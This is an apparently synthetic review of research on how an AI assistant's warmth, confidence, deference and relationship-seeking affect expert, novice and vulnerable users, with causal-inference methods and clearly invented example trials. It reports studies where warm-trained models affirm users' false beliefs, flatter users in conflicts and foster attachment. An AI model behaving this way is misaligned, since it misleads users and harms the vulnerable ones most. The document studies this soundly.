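# How assistant personality affects expert, novice and vulnerable users differently, and how to measure it

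## Assistant personality and effects that differ between users

The personality of an AI assistant is the stable pattern of style in its replies, including how friendly they are, how certain they sound, and how readily they give way to the user's opinion. Developers choose much of this style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to keep a "warm relationship" with users. Everybody gets much the same style, including experts checking a detail, novices who cannot yet tell a good answer from a bad one, and people who have nobody else to talk to. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues,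 2025), 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

We have no reason to expect one style to affect all of these people the same way. It could help most of them a little and harm a few of them a lot, and a study that reports only the average effect would then show a small benefit. Checking for this requires some terms from psychology and the statistics of clinical trials.

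### What counts as a personality

A personality can be stable even when behaviour varies by situation. Someone who jokes with friends and goes quiet at funerals still has one personality. Psychologists call such a set of if-then responses a behavioural signature. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI characters that share one underlying model and differ only in their written persona. The characters' core recommendations converged, but the sceptical character added minor contingencies, as expected from its persona.

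The definition refers to replies because a model's description of itself is a poor guide to them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models standard personality questionnaires and then behavioural tasks. About 24% of the links between questionnaire traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that human studies predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no significant effect on its tendency to conform to users' opinions (β = 0.03, p = 0.67). Researchers who claim to have tested a warm assistant therefore need to show that the replies users read were warm.

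An assistant's personality can also drift during a conversation. A model's default assistant character comes from post-training, the stage after it has learned to predict text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude that this training ties a model only loosely to that character. In the three open-weight models they examined, conversations with emotionally vulnerable users were among the main causes of drift. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that, over 18 turns of conversation, models playing a strongly marked persona kept describing themselves in the same way, while observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed it fell. If distressed users push an assistant out of its assigned style, they receive a different treatment from other users, and a difference in outcomes between groups may come from the assistant's behaviour as well as from the users themselves.

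### Warmth, expressed confidence and deference

Suppose a user writes that her tomato plants have yellow leaves and she thinks they need more water, but she has actually been overwatering them. (This example and all the replies are invented.) A neutral assistant might answer, "Yellow lower leaves often mean too much water. Let the soil dry out first."

*Warmth* is a friendly, caring or emotionally expressive style, separate from what the reply asserts. The warm version would give the same advice but say, "Oh no, after all the care you've given them! Yellow lower leaves often mean too much water, so let the soil dry out first." Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, so it is sensible to check that users do infer it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had a chatbot rewrite neutral answers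 with a friendly opening, emotional words and emojis. Participants gave the warm chatbot a mean warmth rating of 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, which is still on the warm side of the scale, so "neutral" is a relative term in this literature.

*Expressed confidence* is how certain an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right. "This is overwatering. Stop for a week" is confident. "It could be overwatering, though it's hard to tell without seeing the soil" is hedged, because its wording signals doubt. Neither is better in itself. Ideally, an answer is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, but a reader who knows nothing about tomatoes has little way to check this.

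*Deference* is the tendency to yield to the user's view, as in "You know your plants best, so yes, give them more water." Deference that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests is sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the word for excessive agreement, flattery or validation, and point out that a model can contradict a user and still be sycophantic. For example, if a user confesses to having done something wrong and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts what the user said but still flatters them.

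Warmth and deference are easy to confuse because both feel pleasant. Cheng and colleagues tested their effects separately in an experiment with 804 people. Participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct, in either a warm, human-like tone or a machine-like one. Affirmation made participants more certain that they were in the right, but tone made no significant difference to that judgement.

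Another trait, *relationship-seeking*, covers behaviour that builds a personal bond, such as claiming feelings, self-disclosing, or showing investment in the user. An example is "I've been thinking about your tomatoes all day." A reply can be warm without being relationship-seeking.

Researchers cannot easily vary these properties one at a time in real assistants. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training models for warmth also raised their error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), an extraverted assistant averaged 146 words a reply, compared with 90 for a conscientious one.

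### Effects on a person and on a group

Saying that a warm style harms someone means comparing two situations, only one of which happens. Statisticians call the results of these two situations potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the wellbeing score a user would report after a month with the warm assistant, and Y(0) the score the same user would report after the same month with the neutral one. The effect of warmth on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Each person gets only one of the assistants, so nobody observes both scores, and individual effects can't be observed. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out this framework for drug trials, and it applies to assistants without changes.

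Averages are easier to get at. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over the whole population studied. If a coin toss decides who gets which assistant, the two sets of users differ only by chance in everything else, and the difference between their mean scores is a fair estimate of the ATE.

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, asks the same question about a narrower set of people:

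τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Here X is a list of characteristics researchers record about each user, such as loneliness or age, and x is one profile. The vertical bar means "among people for whom". To estimate τ(lonely), researchers compare lonely users who got the warm assistant with lonely users who got the neutral one.

The CATE is still an average. If τ(lonely) is −7, every lonely user might lose 7 points, or half might lose 20 while the other half gain 6. We cannot distinguish these cases from the trial data as described. Some of the literature calls the CATE an "individualized" effect. Sechidis and colleagues follow that usage but add that the CATE describes people who share a profile and is not truly individual.

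### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They describe no real trial or product, and the later discussion of methods will keep returning to them.

Researchers compare a warm style with a neutral one using a wellbeing score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The standard deviation (the usual spread of individual scores around their mean) is 20.

| Invented data | Share of users | Mean with neutral style | Mean with warm style | Effect of warmth |
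|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 20% | 55 | 48 | −7 |
| Other users | 80% | 65 | 68 | +3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 63 | 64 | +1 |

The overall effect is the two conditional effects weighted by group size: 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 + 2.4 = +1. A test that measured only the average, with enough participants to detect a one-point difference, would show better results for the warm style. But one user in five belongs to a group that does worse with it, by an average of 7 points (about a third of a standard deviation). The warm style also doubles the gap between the groups, from 10 points to 20.

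The overall effect of +1 depends on the share of lonely users in the sample. With 30% lonely users it would be zero, and with 40% it would be −1. Two careful trials of the same assistant could therefore produce different answers about whether warmth helps on average, only because they recruited different proportions of lonely people. The conditional effects would be −7 and +3 in both. An average effect is therefore hard to trust without a description of the sample, and one measured in a general survey panel may not apply to users of a companionship app. The remedy is to report the groups separately, though Sechidis and colleagues warn that trials designed to show an overall effect often have too few participants for firm conclusions about subgroups.

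### Moderators, predictors and mediators

In the invented example, loneliness is a moderator, meaning that the size or sign of the effect depends on it. It is also a predictor, meaning that it is associated with higher or lower outcomes. Even with the neutral assistant, lonely users score 55 and the others 65. If lonely users had averaged 58 with the warm style, the effect would have been +3 in both groups, and loneliness would have predicted wellbeing without moderating the effect.

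In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who scored higher on chatbot literacy (familiarity with AI and chatbot concepts) gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. The study doesn't establish whether warmth affects more literate users differently, because the statistical model it describes has no term combining literacy with warmth. Cheng and colleagues did include terms combining user traits with sycophancy. In their 804-person experiment, a positive attitude towards AI amplified the effect of sycophancy on participants' belief that they were in the right (β = 0.30), which makes attitude a moderator.

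A mediator is a step between the trait and the outcome. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or address that person's perspective. This could be how such replies reduce users' wish to make amends, because users aren't prompted to think about the other side. The analysis was exploratory and does not establish that the missing perspective caused the reduction.

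Timing helps to distinguish a moderator, which should exist before the assistant says anything, from a mediator, which arises afterwards. Another moderator in the same study, how objective participants thought their adviser was, is hard to classify this way because people may well have formed that opinion from the reply itself. If so, it is partly a result of the sycophancy whose effect it supposedly modifies.

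### Differences in size and differences in sign

Most of the differences between users that researchers have reported so far are in the size of an effect, not its direction. When Ibrahim and colleagues added an expression of sadness to their test questions, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points. When the added text expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. The warm models were less accurate in all three conditions. Because the sadness came from sentences appended to benchmark questions, the result concerns how models treat sad users, not how those users fare. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a harmful effect was likewise larger among users with certain attitudes.

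In the invented example, the trait helps one group and harms another. Statisticians call this sign reversal a qualitative interaction. It matters mainly for deciding how warm to make the assistant. If warmth harmed everyone, and sad people most, a developer weighing only that outcome would choose less warmth. With a sign reversal, more warmth is worse for some users and less warmth is worse for others.

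Differences in the size of an effect are also harder to interpret than reversals, because they depend on the scale. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 5.4 points on a test of resistance to conspiracy theories. The increase was larger for medicine in points, but larger for conspiracy theories as a proportion of the starting rate, which was low. A reversal in error rates shows up on both scales, since a rate that rises in points also rises in proportion.

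### Naming the outcome

"Users did better with the warm assistant" means little unless the measure is named, because a trait can raise one measure and lower another among the same people. After a live chat about a real conflict from their own lives, participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic assistant higher on quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but were less willing to repair the relationship. A company that looked only at ratings would have judged the sycophantic version to be the better product.

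Accuracy and agreement are also different measures. Yazan and colleagues recorded both whether a participant's answer was correct and whether it matched the chatbot's. A style that simply makes people agree more would reduce underreliance (rejecting the chatbot's right answers) but increase overreliance (accepting its wrong ones). The warm chatbot raised agreement when it was wrong.

Kirk and colleagues measured the widest set of outcomes, in a four-week randomised trial of assistants that sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The effects differed between outcomes. On 100-point scales, relationship-seeking raised ratings of how engaging the assistant was by 7.4 points, mood straight after a chat by 2.5, and sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, by 6.0. It barely changed ratings of helpfulness, and after a month it had no discernible effect on emotional or social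 health.

Liking and wanting the assistant also diverged within individuals. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each participant liked the assistant and how distressed they were at parting from it, which indicated wanting, and 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less. This figure describes changes over time across all versions of the assistant, so it does not isolate the effect of relationship-seeking. From the randomised comparison, which measures that effect more directly, the researchers would expect one additional person to show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

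The name of an outcome should also include when it was measured. The relationship-seeking assistant was 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session.

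## Changing one trait and nothing else

In the invented trial, lonely users score 7 points lower with the warm assistant than with the neutral one. We can attribute that difference to warmth only if the two assistants are otherwise the same. If the warm one also agrees with users more often or gives worse advice, that could explain the lower scores instead. Random assignment makes the groups of users comparable, but it doesn't remove other differences between the assistants.

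Researchers have four main ways to vary a trait. They can rewrite a fixed answer in another style, put an instruction in the system prompt (text a developer places before the conversation), fine-tune the model on examples of the style, or add a steering vector to the model's internal activations.

### Rewriting and prompting

Rewriting gives the tightest control over content, because researchers can inspect both versions before anyone reads them. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of replies to test automatic measures of empathy. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic reply of similar length and content. If the question had a right answer, the researchers gave it to GPT-4o in advance so that the replies would differ in empathy but not in correctness. Raters used the scale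 very differently, but they generally agreed on which reply to a question was more empathetic. A check on rewritten answers will therefore work better if raters compare the two versions than if they score each one alone.

Users can't override a fixed text, but researchers can't learn from it how a conversation would have continued. The method suits questions about a single answer, such as whether novices accept a confident mistake. Even then, a rewrite rarely changes only one trait. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, call this problem feature bundling. A more civil message may also sound more expert or less emotional, so randomising the messages measures the effect of the whole message rather than of its civility alone. Using many rewrites of many answers reduces the risk that one odd phrase produces the result, but it can't separate the effect of warmth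 from that of anything that always accompanies it.

A system prompt allows live conversation and works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access, but it is a coarse control. Kirk and colleagues wrote prompts for graded levels of relationship-seeking and had an automated grader score the replies from 1 to 10. A step equivalent to one unit on their steering scale raised the score by 0.78 points in GPT-4o and 1.83 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 2.39 in a steered Llama model. Because the models differ, this comparison can't separate the effect of the control method from the effect of the model.

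Users can also override a style set by a prompt. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation, for example by telling the assistant to act more like a tool. The prompted models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale. In a trial, the users who most dislike their assigned style could therefore change it.

Prompting a model to be warmer also changes its accuracy, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on two models. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, one detailed warmth prompt raised mathematics accuracy from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered medical reasoning accuracy from 43.4% to 21.7%. The researchers suspect that the prompt's detail helped Llama reason. If so, warmth did not cause all of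 the change, and a fairer comparison would give the neutral assistant an equally detailed prompt.

### A steering vector for relationship-seeking

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the output towards a trait. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the push, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses it. The method requires access to the model's internals, so Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download.

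The researchers trained the vector on preference pairs, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Language models generated the material, an automated grader scored it, and the researchers kept the 89% of cases that scored above 7 out of 10. They then branched the longer conversations at each assistant turn, continuing from both kinds of reply, so that the vector would work whatever the conversation's tone so far. This gave them 16,141 examples.

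Let A be the activations at the chosen layer and π(r | A) the probability that the model produces reply r. Adding the vector v, or subtracting it, changes the log-probability of r by

G(r) = log π(r | A + dv) − log π(r | A),

where d is +1 or −1, drawn at random. If r⁺ is the relationship-seeking reply and r⁻ the relationship-avoiding one, training looks for the v that minimises the average of

−log σ(dβ[G(r⁺) − G(r⁻)]).

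The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so this quantity is small when the term inside it is large. That term is large when adding the vector (d = +1) makes the model favour r⁺ over r⁻, or when subtracting it (d = −1) makes the model favour r⁻ over r⁺. Training therefore produces a single vector that can steer the model in both directions. The constant β, which the researchers set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original.

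After training, a multiplier λ replaces d. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors across different layers and two sizes of Llama, and chose the one that best combined strong control with coherent text. Their trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Before the trials, 297 people took part in a calibration study. Each participant read three prepared conversations, with a negative, zero and positive multiplier λ, and then held a live conversation with λ set randomly between −1.5 and 1.5. They rated each conversation on six scales for relationship-seeking and three for coherence. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. One of the six relationship-seeking scales ran from cold to warm and another from tool to friend, so the vector varies warmth and relationship-seeking together, and the trials cannot separate their effects.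 The linear increase is also an average over participants, so lonely people may not perceive the same increase.

Simulated requests for a different style moved the steered model by less than 0.25 points, but that test used multipliers of ±1.5, which are stronger than any in the trials. Llama without steering shifted about as easily as the prompted models did, so λ = 0 is an unreliable neutral condition. The main analysis therefore compares positive multipliers with negative ones.

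On most of 12 standard benchmarks, the vector kept scores within 2–5% of the unsteered model's for multipliers between −1 and 1. Its one large side effect was on sycophancy scores, which climbed steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials stopped at ±1, so the difference in sycophancy was presumably smaller, but the relationship-seeking assistants were very likely more sycophantic too. When the trials find that relationship-seeking increases attachment, some of the increase may be due to flattery. To rule this out, researchers would need to train against sycophancy at the same time, or vary agreement separately in fixed texts, as Cheng and colleagues did with tone and affirmation.

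### Does warmth training make a model less accurate?

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the desired style. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies to be warmer while aiming to keep their content, and trained five models on the result. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so adjusting the amount of training gives only coarse control over warmth. It is unclear how well a fine-tuned style holds up against users' requests, because Kirk and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model with their simulated requests.

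The journal version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, keeps the preprint's headline result that warmth training raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues found average increases near or below the bottom of that range: 7.43 points on plain questions, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The upper part of the range must therefore come from particular models and conditions.

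Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief, and the problem was worse when the user was sad. In the paper's example, a user who feels low says they think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original corrects them.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage by training some of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. They did this for two models in the preprint and added GPT-4o in the journal version. After cold training, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and cold models consistently made fewer errors than warm ones. In the journal version, the researchers also acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

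Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the comparison still lacks a neutral baseline. They collected 15,870 publicly shared conversations and trained three small models on several versions of them, including one with the replies rewritten to be warm and one with the original replies. Training on the original replies also lowered Llama's scores, by 14 points in mathematics and 9 in truthfulness. On the four test sets that both teams used, models trained on the warm replies scored higher than those trained on the originals in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. The researchers attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

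This is a serious objection to attributing the whole rise in errors to warmth, but it doesn't rule out warmth as a cause. According to the abstract, warmth is not the root cause, but the results section attributes the errors to both the mismatch and the choice of tone. The reply also barely tests the claim about sycophancy. Before any fine-tuning, the three models gave non-sycophantic answers in only 4–6% of cases, which left almost no room for warmth to make them worse.

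Another experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They built a smaller data set that matched the tests and gave it either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task. Most of the losses shrank, but on a test of honesty the uniformly warm models scored 9 to 23 points below the originals and, in all three cases, below the models with a varied tone. This data set had no unaltered version, so even this loss isn't a clean estimate of warmth's effect.

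The two teams also disagree about emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to the questions. Honesty scores rose in all six model versions they tested and resistance to sycophancy improved slightly, but medical reasoning accuracy fell in five. Ibrahim and colleagues instead measured how much emotion widens the gap between a warm model and its original, so both results could be correct.

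Each comparison answers its own question:

| Comparison | What it can show | What remains mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Warm model against the original | The effect of the whole training procedure | Any harm from fine-tuning on those conversations |
| Warm model against a cold one, same conversations | Whether the direction of the style matters | Whether warmth hurts or coldness helps |
| Warm model against one trained on untouched replies | What the warm rewriting adds | The style of the untouched replies, which came from ChatGPT |

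Ibrahim and colleagues found that cold training did little harm, while Shi and colleagues found that neutral training did a lot. The first study used models with 32 billion parameters or more, and the second used models of about 8 billion, trained on roughly ten times as many conversations. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. An experiment that trained the same large models on warm, cold and untouched replies would settle much of the dispute, but nobody has run one yet.

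Some evidence from prompting avoids the problem, since prompting involves no training. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt, errors also increased, by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when the user stated a false belief. The increases were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Warmth seems likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, but the size of the reduction is uncertain and probably varies by model.

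### Users shape the replies they receive

Even if researchers could change one trait and nothing else, they would control only the assistant's tendencies, because what it writes also depends on what the user writes. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll inflames it, so they have very different conversations with the same chatbot. Fresh and Shin conclude that researchers should decide which causal quantity, or estimand, they want to estimate before designing the study.

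The simplest is the effect of assigning users the warm persona instead of the neutral one. The −7 and +3 in the invented trial are effects of this kind. They include everything that follows from the assignment, such as any changes that lonely users' messages cause in the replies. This is the quantity a developer needs when deciding which assistant to release. But it doesn't show whether lonely people react badly to the same warm words that others enjoy, or whether the assistant replies to them differently.

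Comparing users whose transcripts score high for warmth with users whose transcripts score low loses the benefit of randomisation. A cheerful user may prompt warmer replies and also report higher wellbeing for reasons unrelated to the assistant's warmth.

A better approach is to randomise a message inside the conversation. Suppose the software in the invented trial waits until a user describes a problem, prepares a warm and a neutral reply containing the same advice, and tosses a coin to decide which one to send. The estimand is

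E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′) | Q = 1],

where H is the conversation so far, a and a′ are the two replies, and Q = 1 marks the turns at which the software tosses the coin. Because the toss comes after the user has shaped the conversation, it cannot depend on what kind of user this is. Researchers can then estimate the effect separately for lonely users and everyone else.

The result applies only to the turns that were randomised. Because conversations differ, researchers also have to group them by something like topic or tone, and an average across those groups depends on how common each one is. The same words can also differ in meaning depending on what came before. Fresh and Shin point out that a sentence of sympathy may sound sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a dismissive one. A single reply is unlikely to have a detectable effect on wellbeing a month later, so this design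 is better suited to immediate outcomes, such as whether the user accepts the advice.

Some evidence suggests that assistants treat groups differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot with a minimal system prompt. The researchers sorted user messages into five types and replies into seven, then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. They also grouped users by psychological risk (depression, anxiety and loneliness scores) and by strength of attachment to the chatbot.

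When users described distress caused by outside events, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask high-risk users a follow-up question than low-risk ones. When users asked for help, it gave strongly attached users more expressions of care and less advice. Replika, by contrast, asked high-risk users more follow-up questions when they described inner distress, and gave strongly attached users more advice about outside problems.

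Over the four weeks, the probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a distressed user a follow-up question fell by about 7 to 8 percentage points a week. The decline remained when Chu and colleagues kept the mix of user messages the same as in the first week.

The group differences are much less certain than the drift. The study did not assign people to levels of risk or attachment, some groups were small, and Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. Only five differences remained significant after their strictest statistical correction, and all five concerned the topic of conversation. Perhaps high-risk users wrote different things within the same broad type of message. In a trial of warmth, that alone would give the groups different treatments.

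### A checklist for the manipulation

Before putting a difference between groups down to a trait, researchers should do the following:

1. Check the manipulation within each group. Raters who don't know the assignments should score the actual transcripts for warmth, separately for lonely and other users. If the two assistants differ less in warmth among lonely users, the −7 and the +3 are responses to different doses. The raters should also score traits that were supposed to stay the same, especially deference. Users' own impressions are useful but can mislead: Kirk and colleagues found that people rated relationship-seeking assistants 13.2 points higher for remembering past conversations, even when the assistants had no memory of them.

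2. Match content and length. With fixed answers, this means checking every pair. In live conversations, it means comparing the advice and the word counts afterwards, group by group. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, and adjusting for length reduced the estimated rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

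3. Measure accuracy separately from how users respond. Both versions of the assistant should answer the same questions, some of them with a false belief or an expression of emotion added. General benchmarks are not enough. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models matched the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics but still agreed with more false beliefs.

4. Record the exact model version, along with the prompt, settings, memory and dates. If a provider updates the model during a trial, later participants receive a different treatment. The version also limits how far a result carries over. Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 on Llama-3.1-70B, and Ibrahim and colleagues' largest commercial model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Both are older than the assistants most people now use, so anyone applying these findings to a current assistant should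 repeat the accuracy and sycophancy tests on it first.

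## Deciding which users to compare and how to measure them

In the invented trial, warmth makes lonely users do 7 points worse and everyone else 3 points better. Both numbers depend on who counts as lonely. Before a trial starts, researchers have to decide how to score traits like loneliness, distress and expertise, and two reasonable measures of the same trait can put different people in the group.

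### Knowledge, skill and AI literacy

"Expert" can mean several things. For the user with the yellowing tomato plants, domain knowledge is what she knows about plants. Task skill is her ability to work out what is wrong with the plant in front of her, and people who know the facts may still do this badly. AI literacy is her understanding of AI tools, such as knowing that a chatbot can state a falsehood fluently. Self-rated familiarity is how much she thinks she knows about any of this. A retired botanist who has never used a chatbot would score high on domain knowledge and task skill but low on AI literacy.

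In a trial of whether novices accept an assistant's confident mistakes about plants, domain knowledge is the obvious moderator because it lets a user spot the mistake. AI literacy also matters because it may prompt a user to check. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, warn that researchers who don't measure the two separately may mistake a lack of domain knowledge for poor AI literacy.

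Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test, though they are easy to collect. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that gave participants both a self-rating questionnaire and an AI literacy test. The correlation between the two was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest reported a p-value that doesn't fit its correlation. But a separate team, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), found similar results in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. They tested 288 teachers in Taiwan and found correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between self-rated and tested components of AI literacy. One cluster of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored low, and another of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. A trial that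 grouped people by self-rating would count the first cluster as experts.

Tests also predict behaviour better than self-ratings do. GLAT is a test of 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. When 83 students worked on tasks with a chatbot, Jin and colleagues found that GLAT scores predicted their performance better than self-rated proficiency did. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-reports predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on the task.

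A shorter option is AICOS-S, a 12-question test with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. Verí advises using only the total score, because the test has too few questions to score each topic separately. He also distinguishes knowledge from reliance, since someone can know a lot about AI and still rely on it badly. In a trial where overreliance is the outcome, a questionnaire about reliance would nearly measure the outcome twice.

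Researchers usually have to write the domain test themselves, because narrow topics such as tomato plants have no standard test. The questions should cover the knowledge a user would need to spot the assistant's mistakes, without giving the answers away. Some should be hard enough to show differences among people who know the subject well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 19 teachers scored so high that the test probably couldn't measure differences in their knowledge.

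### Scales for loneliness and distress

Researchers mostly use short questionnaires that other people have already validated:

| Scale | What it covers | Total score | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 3 questions | How often a person lacks companionship, feels left out, feels isolated | 3–9, higher is lonelier | Not agreed |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | How many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in and can call on for help | 0–30, higher is better connected | Below 12 |
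| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks | 0–27, higher is worse | 10 or more |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety in the past two weeks | 0–21, higher is worse | 10 or more |
| WHO-5 | Five statements about feeling well in the past two weeks | 0–100, higher is better | Below 50 |

The UCLA scale also has 20-question and 8-question versions. The shorter versions take less time but are less consistent, meaning that answers to different questions go together less closely. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* cites values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, of 0.89 to 0.94 for the full scale and 0.72 to 0.87 for the 3-question version. The 3-question version doesn't use the word "lonely", which may help with people who would rather not describe themselves that way.

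The Lubben scale counts a person's social contacts, whereas the UCLA scale measures how lonely they feel. People can feel lonely despite having a large family, or be content while seeing almost nobody. The UCLA scale fits better when the worry is that a warm assistant deepens a user's feeling of isolation, and the Lubben scale when the worry is that the user has nobody to contradict the assistant's bad advice.

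PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are screens, so a high score is a reason to look further, not a diagnosis. A meta-analysis of about 44,500 people, cited in *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, compared PHQ-9 scores with diagnostic interviews. When the interviews were semi-structured, a score of 10 or more identified 88% of people with a major depressive episode, and 86% of people without one scored below 10. At those rates, if 100 of a trial's 1,000 users were having such an episode, the screen would flag 88 of them and 126 of the other 900, so most of the "depressed" group would not have the condition. A paper that splits its users this way should call them "people scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9". The PHQ-2 is quicker because it keeps only the questions on low mood and loss of interest.

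WHO-5 has five statements, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed", each scored from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Researchers add up the scores and multiply by four. WHO (2024) describes a score below 50 as a reason for further assessment. If the invented trial used WHO-5 as its wellbeing score, the lonely users' drop from a mean of 55 to 48 with the warm style would cross that cut-off, but it wouldn't show how many individuals had crossed it. Cut-offs may also need to change between populations. *Development and Internal Validation of a Predictive Model of Perceived Stress* used a cut-off of 12 for the PHQ-9 because an earlier study had found that it worked best in an Omani sample.

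### Measuring moderators before the assistant is used

Researchers have to collect all of these scores before users meet the assistant. Otherwise the trait may change the scores, and the same group will contain different kinds of people in each half of the trial.

An invented example, separate from the main one, shows how badly this can go. Researchers give 100 users a neutral assistant and 100 a warm one, then test how many questions they answer correctly. Warmth has no effect on anybody's answers. Each hundred contains 40 sceptics, who report low trust in the assistant whatever its style, and 40 trusting users, who always report high trust. Both kinds answer 80% correctly. The other 20 are waverers, who answer 50% correctly and report high trust only if the assistant is warm. The researchers ask about trust at the end and split the results by it:

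| Invented data | Neutral style | Warm style | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust at the end | 70% (sceptics and waverers) | 80% (sceptics) | +10 |
| High trust at the end | 80% (trusting users) | 70% (trusting users and waverers) | −10 |
| Everyone | 74% | 74% | 0 |

Warmth appears to help distrustful users and harm trusting ones only because the waverers moved from one row of the table to the other. The same thing would happen if a confident assistant led some users to rate their own AI literacy higher.

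Let M(1) and M(0) be a user's potential trust scores after using the warm and the neutral assistant. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing users with the same observed trust score M generally has no causal meaning unless M(1) = M(0). Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the researchers group users by a score measured after assignment.

Asking first can also introduce bias, since a user who has just answered three questions about isolation may react differently to a warm greeting. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) call this priming bias in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. They show that, without assumptions about its size, data from a trial that asks first cannot establish even whether an effect on unprimed people is positive or negative. That is a worst case, in which the questions could reverse everybody's response.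 They also cite a comparison of several experiments, which found similar results whether moderators were measured just before the treatment or in an earlier survey.

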